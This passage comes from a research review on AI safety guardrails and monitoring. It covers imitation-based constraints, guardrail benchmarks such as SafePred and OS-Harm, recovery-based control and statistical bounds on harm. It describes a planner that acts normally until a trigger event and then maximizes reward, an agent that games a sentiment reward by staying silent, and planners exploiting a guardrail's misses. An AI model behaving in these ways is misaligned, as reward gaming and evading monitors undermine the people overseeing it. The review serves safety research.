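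In new situations, a Bayesian imitation has to allow for even more possible behaviors. Any candidate model of the doctor has a copy that behaves identically until some event E first happens, then pursues the planner's reward as effectively as possible. The two fit all data from before E equally well. If the copy takes Δ more bits to describe, then under a description-length prior at least a share 2^−Δ of the imitation's weight stays on such copies.

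A planner can therefore behave normally, wait for E and then do whatever earns the most reward. From then on, its total divergence from the imitation is at most about Δ bits, however long it continues. Δ includes the bits needed to describe the reward and E, a term that depends on the imitation's own predictions, and a constant. Δ doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved.

The safety proof for the 2020 agent uses almost the same construction, with the opposite result. That agent plans for the worst credible model, so a copy of the true model that predicts disaster after E makes it hold back. The imitation instead averages over its models, so copies that would do anything after E make extreme behaviour look acceptable.

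More demonstrations help little. As they accumulate, the simplest new events happen and are no longer new, so E has to become more complex. But the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. Cohen and his co-authors compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

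Replacing the Kullback–Leibler penalty with a limit on total variation distance would be worse. The planner would then raise the probability only of actions that are best for its reward, even if it started from a perfect copy of the trusted person. With a limit of 0.01, it could move almost 1 percent of the probability to an action the person would never take.

### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of the language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's lines and was also the imitation model that the agent had to stay close to. After each student reply, another network rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. The agent's total divergence from the base model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens (short pieces of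 text).

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating network scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Short turns also let the agent fit more rewards into an episode, and it switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more. Most of its divergence from the imitation came in the first few replies. After several empty turns, the imitation itself assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the divergence was also concentrated in the first few replies, but the agent kept the conversation silent less consistently.

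A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the imitation would produce about once in 22,000 episodes. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. So the agent was probably further from real people than from the imitation, as the theory predicts. Empty replies were at least as common in longer conversations, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

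A separate language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and preferred the original model's to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time. This is modest evidence. The researchers ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, and they excluded one of those four because the agent had learned too little. The teacher's silence was at worst rude, and its simplicity didn't result from its being optimal, so that step of the theory remains untested. But the experiment does show a planner steering an imitation into a simple, strange pattern and staying there using few nats.

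They propose using the pessimistic imitation instead, which gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the person assigns it. If the person's real policy is among those models, a planner that stays close to this imitation is at least as close to that policy.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitation for a large model. The researchers suggest an ensemble might be a step toward it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that the method may limit how far a system can surpass people.

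### How capable the guardrail has to be

When Bengio launched LawZero, he said that a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World. A weaker guardrail might not understand what a plan would do, just as a medical student might miss the danger in a specialist's treatment. The planner could also predict the guardrail's mistakes and choose actions that exploit them.

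A stronger predictor can reduce the number of unfamiliar actions. In the drug example, a guardrail with access to the chemistry literature might infer that both drugs block the same liver enzyme. Data on other drugs that block this enzyme would then count as evidence about the combination, and the weight on the interaction model might rise from 1 percent to 60 percent before any patient takes both drugs. A guardrail with a poorer grasp of chemistry would not make this connection from the same papers.

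Whether the guardrail keeps pace with a stronger planner depends on how much each improves. If the guardrail's miss rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, a planner that tries 100,000 harmful proposals succeeds 9.5 percent of the time instead of almost always. If the planner then tries ten million, its chance of success returns to 99.995 percent. More computing power can help both, but a guardrail as capable as the planner may still not be enough, because the planner succeeds if the guardrail misses even one harmful proposal.

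The guardrail only has to judge the proposed action, which may be much easier than inventing a good plan, and it can refuse when it is unsure. A very simple guardrail could be safe by refusing everything that no mentor has done, much as MOReL treats unknown steps as disasters. A guardrail needs intelligence to allow new actions safely, so Bengio's requirement applies most strongly to a system that is supposed to do things people haven't done before.

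A builder might try to match the guardrail to the planner by using the same underlying network for both, but the guardrail would then share the planner's errors as well as all its knowledge. If the network wrongly predicts that a drug combination is safe, the planner will propose it and the guardrail will approve it, even if the planner isn't searching for loopholes.

A very capable guardrail might also find evidence about the drug combination that a weaker one would miss, or design a safer test. If no such evidence exists and nobody runs the test, both guardrails have to rely on the prior.

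## Testing predictive guardrails on language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test guardrails on language-model agents that operate computers and use software tools. These guardrails usually rely on a single language model to predict an action's consequences. They don't weight multiple world models or compute a posterior, so the theorems remain untested. The experiments do show how well current models predict harm and how agents use the predictions.

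### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that work through a computer's ordinary interface. In one example, an agent has to get a Python project running and changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project now runs, so a check of the immediate result finds nothing wrong. But other services depended on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

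Before each action, SafePred gives a language model a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, written safety rules and up to seven recent steps. The model writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen and a long-term forecast of whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle that the agent can't undo, or departs from the user's goal. The model doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable on changing screens.

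The model then lists the safety rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes a different action. The score measures the severity of the predicted violations, not the probability of harm, so nobody can compare it with how often harm occurs.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent based on GPT-4o, with Qwen3-Max as the predictor. The OS-Harm benchmark supplied 100 tasks in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and a code editor. Some tasks contain planted malicious instructions, and in others the agent's own shortcuts create the danger. The WASP benchmark supplied 84 web tasks, all with planted instructions. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail from some of the same researchers, checks each action against written rules without forecasting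 its later consequences.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: finished the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77% | 55% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 92% | 17% | 89% | 62% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

SafePred had the best result in every column, and the agent finished more tasks with it than without a guardrail. Better detection probably explains only part of this improvement. In a test by Chen and colleagues, SafePred correctly labeled 90.6 percent of recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe, and HarmonyGuard 89.5 percent. The revised plans may account for much of the rest of the improvement.

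Delayed harm is the reason for forecasting, but the evidence on it is thinner. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as writing a password into a script. A language model judged that the agent broke the rules in three of these tasks without a guardrail, three with HarmonyGuard and none with SafePred. The paper gives SafePred's success rate on these tasks as 35 percent, the same as its overall rate. The paper's other figures imply 11 successes out of 44, or 25 percent, compared with ten without a guardrail. The 44 tasks consist of 22 tasks and a variant of each, so they provide less independent evidence than 44 unrelated tasks would.

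The agent took about three times as long with SafePred and used nearly twice as much text. Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller predictor, with eight billion parameters, on the forecasts of larger models. It was less effective, with the agent following the rules in 94 percent of OS-Harm tasks and finishing 23 percent.

### Giving forecasts more control

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* compares three settings that differ in how much the forecasts constrain the agent. In the first, the agent gets no forecasts. In the second, it can ask for a forecast and choose whether to act on it. In the third, a gate checks the agent's actions and sends back any that the predictor rates as too risky, much as SafePred does.

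The researchers tested four models as agents in two environments, using a copy of each model as its predictor. HarnessAudit consists of office-like workflows with rules about access and private information, and IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks. The workflow figures below are safety scores out of 100, and the household figures are the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed every safety check.

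| Agent | Workflows: none / advice / gate | Household: none / advice / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77 / 73 / 85 | 23 / 24 / 22 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 70 / 70 / 72 | 20 / 20 / 33 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64 / 63 / 75 | 28 / 29 / 21 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73 / 75 / 78 | 28 / 22 / 26 |

The gate improved every agent's safety score in the workflows, but in the household tasks it clearly helped only Gemini. Optional advice made little difference or did harm. With the gate, GLM's task-completion score in the workflows fell from 86 to 77, and the average workflow used more than six times as much text.

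Small differences in this table may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra's household result fell from 28 to 22 percent when it could ask for advice, but it never asked, so forecasts can't have caused the drop. Qwen's safety scores in three sets of workflow runs without forecasts were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. The finding that more prediction doesn't steadily improve safety is still fairly well supported, because the gate had large, opposite effects on Gemini and GLM in the household tasks.

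### Forecasts of later steps

The researchers also tested forecasts separately from their effect on agents. They took recorded runs, stopped each at some action, and asked a predictor whether that action or a particular later one would break a safety rule. Counting the current action as the first, they tested forecasts up to the sixth action in the workflows and the third in the household tasks. Seven models served as predictors.

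Several predictors caught a much smaller share of risky actions after the first step, although their accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high despite such misses because most actions are harmless. If 20 of 1,000 actions are risky and a predictor catches five with no false alarms, its accuracy is 98.5 percent, but its *recall*, the share of risky actions it catches, is 25 percent. The decline varied, and some predictors improved again at later steps.

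This test is harder than the guardrail's task in one respect. To predict whether the fifth action will be risky, a model also has to predict what the agent will do before then. A guardrail that checks every action can assess the fifth action when the agent proposes it. It needs to look further ahead only if the current action could make later harm unavoidable, as the change to the system's Python did.

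### What agents do with a forecast

In one workflow, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing the report, because filing was irreversible. The predictor returned a risk score of zero, partly because the report contained no phone numbers or social security numbers. The agent took this as clearance and filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule. The agent might have filed the report anyway, so the transcript doesn't prove that the forecast caused the violation. In a similar case, an agent published a document after a zero-risk forecast, and the evaluator found nothing wrong.

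In a household task, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and recommended switching the strip off first. The simulation didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, although its explanation still mentioned the live strip. Because the score was below the threshold of 0.7, the gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check. If these scores were probabilities, a threshold of 0.7 would admit some actions that were more likely than not to cause harm.

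The researchers also tested Qwen with altered forecasts. When they kept the gate's verdicts but replaced the explanation the agent received with irrelevant text, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and the task-completion score fell from 82 to 72. When they reversed the verdicts, so that the gate blocked what the predictor considered safe, the safety score rose to 90 and task completion fell to 14. A high safety score therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were good, since an agent that can do very little breaks few rules.

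Another test replaced the forecast with the real result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72 to 82, which suggests that bad forecasts had been part of its problem. Qwen's and GLM's scores hardly changed. Some violations remained even with accurate information about each action, because the check covered only the immediate result and the available safety rules.

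### Recovery instead of refusal

Blocking an action helps only if doing nothing is safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car speeding toward an obstacle. The paper proposes a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with one that leads back to safety.

Their method comes from control theory. Let ℓ(s) be the distance to failure in state s, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative value once failure has happened. The safety value of a starting state is

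V = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ(s_t) ]

V measures how close the system comes to failure under the policy that best avoids it. If V is negative, no policy can avoid failure. The states where V is zero or more make up the *safe set*, and a guardrail has to intervene before the system leaves it.

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and can brake but not turn. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. If the agent keeps its speed for one more second, the car will be 30 metres from the wall and unable to stop in time. A check of only that second finds no collision, but a guardrail that calculates V brakes now, while the car can still stop.

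Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate these values from text descriptions and choose recovery actions. In a driving test where each model steered by itself, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77 percent of runs and failed in 19 percent. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 40 percent and failed in 59 percent. A controller with exact knowledge of the simulated world succeeded in 85 percent.

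A later experiment used ReGuard to protect other driving agents and compared it with a monitor that stopped the car when it predicted that the next action would cause a failure. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. Unlike ReGuard, it didn't increase the number of cars that reached the goal. Adding a recovery policy to the monitor barely helped, because the warnings came too late.

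ReGuard often overestimated its ability to recover. It had flagged as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions after which its own recovery attempt failed. In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, and so did GPT-4o without special training, but the test was too small to show much. The method also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, and many tasks on real computers don't have one.

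A Bayesian guardrail could also use recovery actions. If the true model is in the credible set, the worst credible harm bounds the harm from a recovery action as well as from the planner's proposed action. The guardrail could then compare acting, recovering and doing nothing, provided the harm variable includes later harm resulting from each choice.

### How to test a claimed bound

Many evaluations measure only part of the path from a forecast to an outcome. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that cites 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that studies of world models often report accuracy without showing which prediction changed a plan. Tests of behaviour record collisions but not what the model had predicted. None of the evaluations they examined combined measurements of the model's internal state, its ranking of alternative actions, physical harm, timely intervention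 and recovery from a bad update.

A test of an upper bound should look for harm that occurs more often than the bound allows. Suppose a guardrail gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the probability of harm from each of 2,000 independent actions. At most 20 should cause harm on average. If 35 do, the bound is almost certainly wrong, since 35 or more would occur less than 0.2 percent of the time at a true rate of 1 percent. Two harms wouldn't count against the bound, although they might mean the guardrail is too cautious. In the bandit simulation, the researchers knew each action's true probability of harm, but a test on a real agent shows only whether harm happened, so it has to measure how often harm occurs across groups of actions.

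Checking calibration by group matters most for rare harms, because the overall figure can be good despite failures on the few most dangerous actions, as in the bandit simulation. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration separately by hazard type, severity and forecast horizon.

Testers also need to hold out whole kinds of action, because a random split puts similar tasks in both the training and test sets. With the paired OS-Harm tasks, for example, a guardrail could train on one task and be tested on its variant. Chen and colleagues produced the training examples for their smaller predictor on OS-Harm and evaluated it on the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar tasks. A stricter test would remove one kind of action, such as bank transfers, from the training and tuning data, then measure harm on that kind alone.

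Tests should use proposals from a planner that searches, because the optimizer's curse can make a guardrail's harm estimates much too low on the proposals a planner selects, even if they are accurate on ordinary ones. In the main SafePred experiments, the agent offered only one candidate action at a time. A tester could have the planner generate 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, pick the highest-scoring one that the guardrail admits, and see whether harm increases with the number of candidates.

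Wang and colleagues recommend a test to find out why it increases, though their survey found no established version of the test. Testers run the same candidate actions, from the same starting state, through the learned model and an independent simulator. They then count the harmful actions that the learned model predicted to be safe, and measure how much worse the action chosen using the learned model was than the best available one. The simulator must not share the learned model's errors, or both will give the same wrong answer.

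### How many trials a safety claim needs

Even a perfect record supports only a limited claim. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 3,000 trials without harm, p, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the harm rate, is just under 0.1 percent. This doesn't show that the rate is zero, because a rate of one in 1,500 would produce the same result about 14 percent of the time.

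| Rate of harm to rule out | Trials needed if none causes harm | Trials needed if one causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

By this standard, the SafePred results are weak evidence about rare harm. One violation in 100 OS-Harm tasks is compatible with a rate of up to 4.7 percent. Zero violations in 44 long-term tasks is compatible with a rate of up to 6.6 percent, or nearly 13 percent if each pair of tasks counts as one trial.

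The trials also have to be independent and resemble the intended use. Running 100 tasks 30 times each gives 3,000 runs but covers only 100 situations. If none of those tasks leads to harm, as many as 3 percent of similar tasks might still cause harm. Developers who fix the guardrail after a failure need new trials, because the earlier ones tested a different system. The risk estimate also depends on whether a trial is a single action or a whole run, since risk adds up over a run.

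Testers can save effort by concentrating on dangerous situations. If a situation comes up once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 trials of it without harm put an upper bound on its contribution of about one harm per million uses. This bound requires knowing how often the situation comes up and leaves out dangers nobody thought to test.

### Lower bounds on a language model's harm

The calculation for zero harms is a one-sided case of the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a standard method for estimating a probability from repeated trials. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) starts from the two-sided version, which gives an upper limit of 0.12 percent for 3,000 harmless trials. The lower limit is zero whenever the sample contains no harm. To get a more useful lower limit, the paper uses the exact probability that a language model assigns to each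 text it might write.

The model writes one token at a time, so its possible responses to a prompt form a tree. Multiplying the token probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that branch. A classifier or a person decides which text is harmful, and once the beginning of a response is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. The probabilities of separate harmful branches can therefore be added:

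sum of the probabilities of the harmful branches found ≤ true probability of a harmful response

Suppose a search finds three separate harmful beginnings to a response, with probabilities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.005 percent. The model then responds harmfully to this prompt at least 0.065 percent of the time. At that rate, random sampling would need about 1,500 responses on average to find one example.

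To find harmful branches faster, Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless responses and steer the search in the direction of the difference. Steering changes only which branches are explored. The probabilities still come from the original model, so a poor direction makes the lower bound smaller but never too high. Unlike a statistical limit, the bound has no allowed probability of being wrong, but it does depend on the classifier, because harmless text marked as harmful would raise the total.

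Such a bound can refute a safety claim. If a developer says a model responds harmfully to a prompt at most once in 10,000 times, a lower bound of 0.065 percent, or 6.5 in 10,000, disproves the claim, provided both use the same settings and definition of harm. But a small lower bound doesn't establish safety. If the search finds harmful branches with a total probability of one in a billion, the true probability of harm could still be 1 percent, because the search may have missed harmful branches that are far more probable.

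An equally certain upper bound from the tree would require accounting for nearly all the harmless responses, which is infeasible for long text. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 90 percent, the whole response has a probability of about seven in ten billion, and a million such responses would cover less than 0.1 percent of the total probability.

The method also covers only one response to a fixed prompt. An agent's next prompt depends on what a website or program returns, and the language model's token probabilities don't include the probability of that reply. A tester could use the method to show that an agent proposes a dangerous command too often in a given situation, but would need a world model to work out how often the agent reaches that situation and what the command does.
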